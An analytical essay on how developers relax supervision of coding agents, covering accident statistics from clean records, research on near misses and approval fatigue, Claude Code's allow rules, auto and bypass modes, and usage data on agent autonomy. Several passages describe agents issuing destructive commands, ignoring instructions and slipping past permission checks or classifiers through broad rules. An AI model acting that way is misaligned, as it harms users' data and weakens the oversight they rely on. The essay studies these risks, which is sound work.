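The chance of an accident depends on what the agent can reach, although the example so far has given every session the same independent chance. Suppose ten of the forty developers work with production credentials and have an accident once in 500 sessions, while the other thirty work in disposable containers and have none. The expected total is still 15 accidents and the average is still 1 in 2,000 sessions, but no developer faces that average risk. A developer with production credentials who relied on the average would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

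Accidents can also affect many developers at the same time. Suppose an attacker corrupts a software library that all forty developers use, and that this happens on one working day in 500. Each attack may reach all forty on the same day. A clean record then consists of 75 clean days, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack rate of 1 in 25 days. Counting the 30,000 sessions does not lower that bound.

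### Feynman on the shuttle's record

The classic statement of the error is in Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on Challenger. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Reviewers often accepted a risk because earlier flights had taken it without failure. He compared this to Russian roulette, where the first shot going off safely "is little comfort for the next."

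The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled the disagreement, because they were nearly as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79 percent at the engineers' rate and almost 100 percent at the managers' rate.

The comparison with Russian roulette is slightly too strong for an agent, because the player knows that the gun is loaded. Suppose instead that the player thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is loaded, and spins the cylinder before each shot. After ten pulls without a shot, that chance falls to 14 percent. The developer's situation is more like this, since the agent may really be as safe as it seems. A long run without accidents is evidence of safety, though taking the risk again may still be a bad bet.

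Feynman's better argument is that if the chance of failure were really 1 in 100,000, NASA would see only a string of perfect flights, whereas if it were much higher, a reasonable number of flights would also include troubles and near failures. NASA had seen such signs. He argued that officials misread them when they claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he pointed out, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

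The same reasoning makes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, more informative than accidents. Suppose that for every session in which the agent destroys something unrecoverable, there are nine in which it issues an equally destructive command but a backup or a missing permission prevents the harm. (This ratio is invented for illustration.) Over 750 sessions, the developer should expect three or four near misses and has a 97 percent chance of at least one, compared with a 31 percent chance of an accident. A developer who logs near misses is therefore much more likely to discover the danger in that period than one who counts only accidents.

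### When old evidence stops applying

These calculations all assume that the next session comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Three kinds of change break that assumption, and developers often make or accept them because they have had no accidents so far.

*The model or tool changes.* If the maker releases a new model after session 600, the developer has only 150 sessions with the current agent, and the bound rises from 1 in 250 to 1 in 50. That bound is too pessimistic if the new version resembles the old one. A developer who thinks it does might count each old session as half a session, for an effective total of 450 and a bound of 1 in 150. One half is a judgment and may be wrong in either direction, since an update can also make the agent safer.

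Feynman thought the shuttle's flight software was tested the right way, and it was the only part of the program he praised without much reservation. Programmers checked each new line and then larger and larger sections, and an independent group then tested the release as a hostile customer would. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the software had worked for so long. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part could cause errors in another, and that NASA should save money by requesting fewer changes instead.

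*The tasks grow riskier as trust grows.* Suppose the developer used the agent to repair tests for 700 sessions and then, reassured, gave it 50 sessions of database migrations, all without accidents. Only those 50 sessions count toward the bound for migrations, which is about 1 in 17. The first 700 may show that the agent follows instructions and edits carefully, but they contain few opportunities to destroy a database. Sessions may also get longer, and an agent that takes 500 actions has many more chances to go wrong than one that takes 10, even if the developer counts each as a single session.

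The shuttle's main engines provide a parallel. Engineers had experience running them at 104 percent of rated power, but later flights with heavier payloads would need 109 percent. They assumed that turbine blades would crack about twice as fast at 109 percent, so they halved the operating times to compare the two. Feynman noted that nobody had studied the uncertainty this introduced. The certification limit also eventually moved to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks.

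*The agent gains new credentials.* This can raise the accident rate even if the model and the task stay the same. In the near-miss example, the agent issued a destructive command in one session out of 200, and something stopped the harm nine times out of ten. If the usual barrier was the lack of a production password, giving the agent that password could raise the accident rate from 1 in 2,000 to as much as 1 in 200. At that higher rate, the chance of another 750 clean sessions would be about 2 percent instead of 69 percent. The only earlier evidence of this danger was in sessions that the developer had counted as clean.

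### Decisions from experience

Few developers do this arithmetic, so their confidence after 750 quiet sessions depends largely on how people respond to rare events they have learned about through experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Haifa faced a series of choices between two options. Half read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked, for free, to see sample payoffs. They then made one choice for real money.

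In the problem most like using a coding agent, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Among students who had read the probabilities, 64 percent chose it, compared with 28 percent of those who had learned the odds by pressing buttons. Answering approval prompts resembles the small certain loss, and working in bypass mode resembles the gamble. Across the experiment's six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if experience leads people to give rare events too little weight.

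Students who learned from experience stopped early, after a median of 15 presses in total, so 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the losing gamble, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected chose to gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent draws also mattered more, with payoffs in the second half of each student's sample predicting 75 percent of final choices and those in the first half predicting 59 percent.

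The students may have judged their samples sensibly but been misled by them, like the 27 or 28 developers with clean records. Or they may have given the rare event too little weight even when they had seen it often enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Fox and Hadar argued for the first explanation in 2006. Barron and Ursino themselves argue that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. If misleading samples were the whole explanation, showing developers the pooled record of all forty would correct their choices.

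The most thorough test so far supports both readings in part. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig analyzed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They confirmed the effect, but it averaged 9.7 percentage points, much less than in the 2004 experiment. The gap nearly disappeared when both options were risky. When one option was safe, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. A developer who compares approval prompts with letting the agent run is closer to the case with a safe option, at least if the developer thinks of the prompts as safe.

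Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials. But when Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials where people saw frequencies close to the true ones, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. The evidence on recent draws was less consistent. Of 21 earlier studies, ten found that people gave more weight to recent outcomes, nine found no difference, and two found the opposite.

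None of these experiments involved coding agents, and *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) describes how much laboratory tasks simplify real decisions. The rarest event in the 2004 study had a probability of 2.5 percent, fifty times the accident rate in the worked example. Developers also learn about accidents from more than their own sessions. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) treats warnings and personal experience as two separate ways of learning about risk, both powerful but imperfect. People tend to give too much weight to rare events they read about, so a developer who has just read about a wiped database may be too cautious. After 750 sessions without an accident, a developer may instead be too bold.

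### Near misses read as successes

Experiments suggest that a near miss often makes a developer less careful, when it should do the opposite. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Participants read that the manager's mission had either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed.

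In a second set of studies, participants ran a simulated vehicle day by day, with estimates of the risk of wheel damage and payoffs that depended on the results. In one of these experiments, described in the paper's online supplement, Dillon and Tinsley included a paragraph about past near misses in only one group's briefing. People with the near-miss information made riskier choices and felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A developer might similarly feel more comfortable with an agent after a close call, even while knowing that its failure rate has not changed.

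*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested how people respond to close calls, using scenarios about a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and the developer restores it from Git, the developer can conclude that the safeguards work, or can notice that the folder next to it had no backup.

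Other studies disagree on whether near misses make people more or less careful. AIHA, a professional association for workplace health, overstates the evidence in *Interpreting Near Misses* when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. In one experiment in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, a previous near miss made people choose safer responses when the options were presented as gains. The literature review in *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers became more careful after a close call and some in which they became less careful. The reassuring effect is therefore well supported in some settings but does not hold in all of them.

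People have to notice a near miss before they can interpret it. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen point out that near misses are commonly small, unremarkable failures that cause no immediate harm. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen's research at NASA found that the agency recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. An individual developer who runs an agent unattended has no such system for recording near misses, and may not notice a blocked command that scrolls past in a log.

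### How much trust a clean record earns

The strongest argument for relaxing supervision after a clean run is that the run is evidence, and a developer who refused to learn from it could never trust any tool. If an agent had an accident rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 750 clean sessions would be about 1 in 1,900, so a developer who feared a rate that high should largely give up that fear. The run is also evidence about the developer's working conditions. In the earlier example, a quarter of the forty developers had dangerous conditions. After 750 clean sessions, a developer who did not know which group they were in could lower their estimate of the chance of being in the dangerous group from 25 percent to 7 percent.

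Feynman himself reasoned from past performance when the record justified it. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had studied each failure and fixed many of the causes. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds a flight, that meant a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission from unknown problems alone, to which he added the risk from known faults that nobody had yet fixed. A developer with a log of an agent's mistakes could make a similar estimate by counting the mistakes, checking whether they are becoming rarer, and allowing for known faults that remain unfixed.

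Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on how much damage an accident does. Suppose that answering prompts takes three minutes per session and, generously, that it would prevent every accident. At the Bayesian estimate of 1 accident in 1,250 sessions, an accident that takes 40 hours to repair adds an expected loss of about two minutes per session, so the developer saves time on average by dropping the prompts. If the accident destroys customer records and takes 400 hours to repair, the expected loss is about 19 minutes per session and the prompts are worth keeping.

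Using the rule-of-three bound of 1 in 250 would have led to the wrong decision in the first case. It puts the expected loss at nearly ten minutes, so the developer would keep prompts that take more time than they save. At the agent's true rate of 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is just over one minute. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious bound can lead to a bad decision in this way.

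A clean record is most informative for frequent, reversible actions, where mistakes do little harm and the developer will see enough of them to learn the rate. For irreversible actions, one person's sessions are usually too few, and the evidence has to come from pooled records, logged near misses or deliberate tests. It also has to come from sessions with the kind of supervision that the developer plans to use. If someone reviewed every action for 750 sessions and rejected four dangerous ones, the record is clean because of the rejections. Without the approval prompts, the same agent could have had four accidents, or about one in every 190 sessions.

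## How approving each action becomes a habit and then a setting

A clean record under supervision is weaker evidence that an agent can be trusted if the developer didn't read the approval prompts carefully. The developer with the invoice program might start in Claude Code's Manual mode and read every prompt, then begin to skim, then approve by reflex, save allow rules and finally turn the prompts off. This path is a reconstruction from studies that each cover part of it. Some developers skip steps, and many never turn the prompts off.

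### Reading and skimming

Before the agent runs the tests, the developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a list of answers. At this stage the developer reads each request and decides whether to approve it, which takes a few seconds and breaks their concentration. This lets them compare the action with the task and refuse it before anything happens, whereas a review of the finished code comes too late to prevent the action.

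Even a careful reader may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) links 31 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files to uninformative prompts. In one of its examples, a project has a malicious dependency. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build script reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

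After a few weeks of similar prompts, the developer starts to skim. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed, and 21 percent said they approved by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster."

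Skimming saves time and can be a sensible policy. In the same survey, 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent at unexpected ones. But someone skimming a familiar-looking request would probably notice a deletion command and might still miss that its path points one folder too high. Starting to skim was a decision if the developer chose which requests deserve attention, but not if they simply came to read less than before.

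### Approving by reflex

Eventually the developer presses "Yes" before reading the command. This saves a little more time but removes almost all of the check. The session's log still looks the same as it did in the first week, with a person approving every command.

Developers do not seem to make a clear decision to become less careful about permission requests. A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all similar. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Even among those who carefully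 reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

Growing trust can make approving by reflex feel justified. GitLab's *Building trust in agentic tools* (2026) reports on research with 13 users of such tools. GitLab sells an agent platform, and its post does not explain how the researchers analyzed what users told them. They found that trust grew through many small good experiences rather than a single breakthrough, and that one serious failure could erase weeks of it. Some of these experiences concern safety, such as an agent asking for confirmation before a critical change. Others, such as an agent remembering a user's coding style or anticipating a routine, make the agent pleasant to work with but give the user almost no evidence about whether it will delete the wrong database. GitLab still treats this trust as something for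 companies to encourage, starting with low-risk work.

### Research on warnings and automation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that measured it. The first used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition, recovered partly between days, and fell less if the warnings varied in appearance. In the second, people received permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks. They heeded the warnings less and less, though the decline was smaller for people who saw varied designs.

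People may also pay little attention to such requests from the start. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3 percent of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. But people do not ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third of Firefox's. The warnings differed between the two browsers, and the users may have differed too.

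Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a machine poorly because it usually works. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures.

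Much of this plausibly applies to coding agents. Developers often do something else while an agent works, its approval prompts look alike, and it succeeds most of the time. If the parallel holds, a senior engineer is no less prone to complacency than a beginner.

Other parts of these findings apply less well to coding agents. Clicking through a browser warning means ignoring advice to stop, whereas an approval prompt usually concerns a step the developer wants. The researchers knew when the simulator had failed and could count the misses, but nobody has a list of the approved commands that a developer should have refused. The participants also could not switch off the monitoring task, as a developer can with one keystroke. And a developer can often undo a mistake, which weakens the case for reading every prompt.

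The closest evidence from coding agents concerns code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents, with 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first and last tenth, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period.

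Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who looks equally hard at better code will find less to comment on and approve more of it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the period. The results are consistent with habituation, but improvements in the agents could also explain them.

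### What the 93 percent figure can show

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. The most quoted number on it is from Anthropic's John Hughes, who writes that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. He does not say how many users or prompts this covers, over what period, or how Anthropic counted.

Even with those details, the figure could not separate careless approval from mostly harmless requests. Let b be the share of requests that a careful reader would refuse, and r the share of those that the developer actually refuses. If the developer never refuses an acceptable request, the approval rate is 1 − b × r. A rate of 93 percent means only that b × r = 0.07, and many pairs of values satisfy that:

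| Requests per 1,000 that deserve refusal | Share of them refused | Bad requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 0 | 93% |
| 140 | 50% | 70 | 93% |
| 280 | 25% | 210 | 93% |

The developer in the first row supervises perfectly, while the one in the last row misses three out of four bad requests. The average may also combine users who behave differently. If everyone saw the same number of prompts, and seven in ten users approved everything while the other three refused about 23 percent, the overall approval rate would still be 93 percent.

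Refusals are ambiguous as well, since a developer may refuse a harmless command because they prefer another approach to the task. The approval rate also depends on which prompts appear. When a careful developer saves an allow rule for a test command, those easy approvals are no longer counted, so their approval rate falls although their supervision has not changed.

Dangerous requests appear to be uncommon. Anthropic had only 52 examples for a test set of real actions in which the agent overstepped, and Hughes's post explains that the set is small because each example requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. But the examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so any that nobody noticed are missing.

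Salerno and colleagues cite the 93 percent as an instance of approval fatigue, but the figure is not enough to support that claim. It does show that 93 interruptions out of 100 did not stop the agent from doing what it had proposed, which matters to Anthropic's argument for fewer prompts. To measure attention, a researcher would need to know which requests were bad, for example by planting some, and count how many the developer caught.

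### Saving allow rules

Tired of approving `npm test` each time, the developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then saves a rule for `npm test *` in a settings file, and the rule applies to all future sessions anywhere in that Git repository. (Approvals of file edits expire at the end of the session.) An approval given while fixing an invoice test therefore still applies a year later, when the tests may connect to a different database.

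Creating a rule that allows one kind of action is better than approving by reflex, because the developer has decided what kind of action to allow. A narrow rule may also help the developer pay attention by removing a repetitive prompt, so that the remaining prompts are more likely to deserve a look. Claude Code offers to create a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

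The developer no longer reviews the command before it runs. The rule matches the command's text, so an approved `npm test` runs whatever test script the project currently contains. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked a command's text and missed its effect.

Rules can also be much broader than the request that prompted them. A programmer's blog post from early 2026, *Claude Code (Part 4)*, describes choosing "don't ask again" when the agent first ran a PowerShell command. Claude Code saved `Bash(pwsh:*)`, which covers every command that starts with `pwsh`. Since `pwsh` launches a command shell, the rule allows nearly anything the developer could type there. A developer who has been approving prompts by reflex may not notice how much the rule allows.

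Another developer's post, *Stop asking me* (2026), explains a rule that allows all shell commands, `Bash(*)`. The developer recommends approving reads in advance but not writes, yet acknowledges that the rule covers production deployments. Instead of blocking those, the developer relies on "workflow discipline", meaning that the agent deploys only when explicitly asked. This was plainly a decision, because the developer knew the risk, named the alternative and gave a reason. The reason is weak, though, because agents do not always follow instructions. Zhong and colleagues counted 56 reports in which an agent did not, and in 28 of them the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working context during a long session.

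*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. It also cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. A correctly configured sandbox keeps a fixed limit on what the agent can reach.

In auto mode, Claude Code checks most actions against the user's allow rules before sending them to the classifier. Under a broad rule such as `Bash(*)`, the shell commands most capable of doing damage would never reach the classifier. Hughes says many users had set up such rules for convenience in Manual mode. Auto mode therefore suspends broad rules, including those that allow blanket shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters such as Python, and rules for package managers' run commands. Hughes calls the list a best effort and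 says it will inevitably be incomplete.

Because these rules return when a session leaves auto mode, leaving it can reduce oversight. The Gusto engineer leaves auto mode near production to check each call by hand. If a developer with an old `Bash(*)` rule did the same, most shell commands would run with neither a classifier nor a prompt. To check them by hand, the developer would first have to delete a rule they may not remember saving.

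### Turning the prompts off

By now the developer has little reason to keep the remaining prompts, and the software makes it easy to remove them. In recent versions of Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command can include "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so the developer can change how the whole session is supervised while approving one command. The keyboard shortcut for changing modes also switches to auto mode without asking for confirmation.

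Bypass mode takes more effort because the developer has to enable it when starting Claude Code and, the first time, accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code saves that acceptance and skips this step in later sessions. A developer can also make bypass mode the default in their personal settings, but Claude Code ignores that choice in a project's settings, so downloading someone else's repository cannot turn the checks off.

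If no command-line flag or configured default applies, LangChain's Deep Agents Code restores the last Manual or Auto mode that the user selected. It does not restore YOLO mode, which the user has to choose explicitly, but the user can make that choice last by setting it as the default. The software asks the user only once to acknowledge the risk of YOLO mode.

Accepting a warning about bypass mode is the clearest decision on this path, but the developer makes it with a distorted view of what they are giving up. Someone who has stopped reading prompts loses very little by removing them, because they were no longer checking the agent's actions. They still lose the pause before each action, when even an inattentive developer might notice something odd, and some sense of what is going on. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed found individual permission messages easy to understand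 but, after bypassing them, was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

Their survey also shows that developers do not inevitably stop approving each action. While 40 percent of respondents said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring, 22 percent refused to give blanket permission and wanted to be asked every time. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show how many were moving from one group to the other.

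### When software learns from approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a research prototype of a coding agent that changes some settings itself instead of leaving every change to the developer. It adjusts how often it consults developers based on their past responses. The researchers first surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

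Hedwig scores each proposed action with a small statistical model, a logistic regression whose 13 inputs include the size of the change, how much it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig silently approves actions that score above 0.90, approves those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them for later inspection, and asks the developer about the rest. Each decision the developer makes updates the model. After five approvals of changes to a utility file, for example, Hedwig is less likely to ask about that file in later sessions.

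A second mechanism uses the approval rate directly. If the developer has approved at least 90 percent of past requests, Hedwig infers that they want fewer check-ins and can skip the review of low-risk plans. The average Claude Code user, who approves 93 percent of requests according to Anthropic, would pass that threshold.

Hedwig's inference from past approvals is circular if the developer wasn't paying attention. A tired developer approves nearly everything, so Hedwig infers that they want less supervision and asks less often. The developer then has fewer chances to refuse, and the actions Hedwig approves silently produce no new answers that could show the inference was wrong. Salerno and colleagues warn against using past approvals this way, since repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. Auto mode's classifier can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale by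 treating approval of one action as consent to another.

Hedwig has several protections against this. Developers can set hard limits that no approval history overrides, and can withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest. Changes to security-sensitive files still trigger a review of the plan, whatever the developer's approval rate. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could help distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones, but the 90 percent rule uses only the approval rate. The prototype also does not yet consider whether an action is reversible.

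Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented developers and have not yet run a formal user study. They gave it 20 synthetic decisions from either a cautious or a permissive developer, replayed three times, and had it complete two programming tasks with 11 write operations. It checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. Another language model, given each developer's stated rules, judged that the cautious developer needed four check-ins and the permissive one none. Hedwig made all four check-ins judged necessary for the cautious developer, while Claude Code, which had the same preferences in an instruction file, made two.

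The test shows that Hedwig can respond to a developer's preferences, but not whether those preferences are safe. The judge concluded that the permissive developer needed no check-ins because their rules required none on such tasks. By that standard, the amount of supervision would also be right for a developer who had drifted into approving everything. The researchers suggest giving recent decisions more weight in a future version so that Hedwig follows changing preferences more closely. That version would also reduce its check-ins sooner if a developer's attention were fading.

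## Evidence that developers grant agents more freedom as they gain experience

Records from Claude Code show that people who have run more sessions let the agent act without approval more often, which fits the expectation that developers move from reading permission prompts to removing them. They also interrupt the agent more often while it works. It is hard to tell whether their supervision has weakened or only changed form, because most studies compare different people and very few follow the same people over time.

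### Auto-approve and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic runs the service that Claude Code connects to, so its researchers could link the requests in each session and count what users did instead of asking them. They looked at people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and measured experience by number of sessions.

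People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval, a setting called full auto-approve, about 20 percent of the time. This share rose gradually to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts to work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

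Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so people using full auto-approve had chosen to turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. The figures also don't cover what the agent could access, so they can't show how much risk these people took.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

The study was published 152 days after the sign-up cutoff, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. The experienced end of the curve therefore represents a small group of very heavy users, while the inexperienced end includes everyone who tried the product.

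This difference could produce the whole rise without anyone changing their behavior. Suppose one in five new users always uses auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody switches. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40 percent of those who do. Something like this is plausible, since a developer who doesn't stop to answer prompts can run more sessions in a day, and people who distrust the agent are more likely to give it up. Anthropic takes the gradual curve as a sign that trust accumulates steadily, but this kind of selection would also produce one.

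Anthropic also released new models during the period, so a developer's 750th session may have run on a better model than their tenth. A developer who gives a better agent more freedom may be responding sensibly to the improvement. Separating that response from drift would require comparing developers with different amounts of experience who were using the same model in the same week.

### How long agents run unattended

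Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked per turn. The median stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The researchers argue that better models cannot be the only cause, because the increase was smooth across model releases. They suggest that heavy users were coming to trust the agent, that people were giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the number of users doubling by mid-February and to people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If changes in users and tasks can shorten the longest turns, they could also have lengthened them in the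 autumn.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics to software teams, reports that the 99.9th-percentile Claude Code run at its client companies lasted 94 minutes in the spring of 2026. Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish found that a new model affected run length. The longest runs stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, then spiked above 150 minutes with its successor, Opus 4.7, before settling near 90.

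Jellyfish's turn durations include idle time. In a small sample of long runs, one agent spent over three hours waiting for automated tests, and another only checked on something every ten minutes. Jellyfish also reports that in 83 percent of the longest turns, the human was active for no more than 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent of ordinary turns. This is almost true by definition, because Jellyfish ends a turn when the human steps in. A long turn shows that a developer left the agent alone, but not that the agent did anything the developer should have checked.

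### Changed or weakened supervision

Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight depends on whether a person can intervene at the right moment, and requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety.

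Some evidence supports the idea that people give agents more freedom because they are better able to direct them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate the user's expertise at the task. A novice's prompt led to about five agent actions, and an expert's to about twelve. The gap was smaller after controlling for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the five-level expertise scale was then associated with 9 percent more actions per prompt, or about 41 percent from bottom to top. Novice sessions reached verified success, such as passing tests or committed work, 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. But success rates are weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents, and an expert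 in accounting rules may not notice that a command will delete a database.

The less favorable interpretation starts from how rarely users interrupt agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns alone. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions were independent of each other, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in 31 percent of sessions and a new user in 19 percent. Leaving the other sessions uninterrupted is fine if they were going well, but a low interruption rate alone cannot show whether they were, and neither can a high approval rate.

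A model classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much, at 17 percent. Less often, people had already received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action is not listed as a separate reason, though Anthropic's list is not exhaustive and some of the corrections may have prevented damage. The 9 percent therefore seems to measure mostly how often people steer the work.

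An approval prompt holds a command back until the developer answers, whereas an interruption has to arrive while the command is still running. A developer who sees the agent take a poor approach to the invoice program can stop it after a minute and lose little, but will usually be too late to stop it from emptying the customer table. Monitoring can therefore replace approval for slow or reversible work, but not for fast, irreversible actions.

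Nobody has published a test of another prediction that follows from Anthropic's explanation. If people interrupt more because they have moved to auto-approve, they should interrupt much more in auto-approved sessions than in others. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns and each kind has a constant interruption rate. For the average to rise from 5 to 9 percent as auto-approve rises from 20 to 40 percent of sessions, users would have to interrupt about 21 percent of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1 percent in the rest. A smaller gap would mean that something else was also raising the rate, such as harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions in a footnote.

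Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The researchers present this as a good sign because people got better results with less effort. They present the rising interruption rate among customers as a good sign too, because it suggests active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right, since the figures cover different people and different units. But if a rise and a fall both count as reassuring, the number of interventions alone cannot show whether supervision is adequate.

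In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in an estimated 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the lower figure does not necessarily reflect greater trust. The estimates came from a model that often overestimated human involvement, so both figures are upper limits. The model classified only 0.8 percent of all actions as irreversible.

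### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

Outside researchers cannot see Anthropic's records, but they can study public ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool from Entire.io that logs coding-agent sessions alongside the code they produce. The first release, in April, covered 205 repositories. The September version covers 707, with almost 18,000 sessions, more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls from 589 people. Claude Code accounts for about 69 percent of the sessions.

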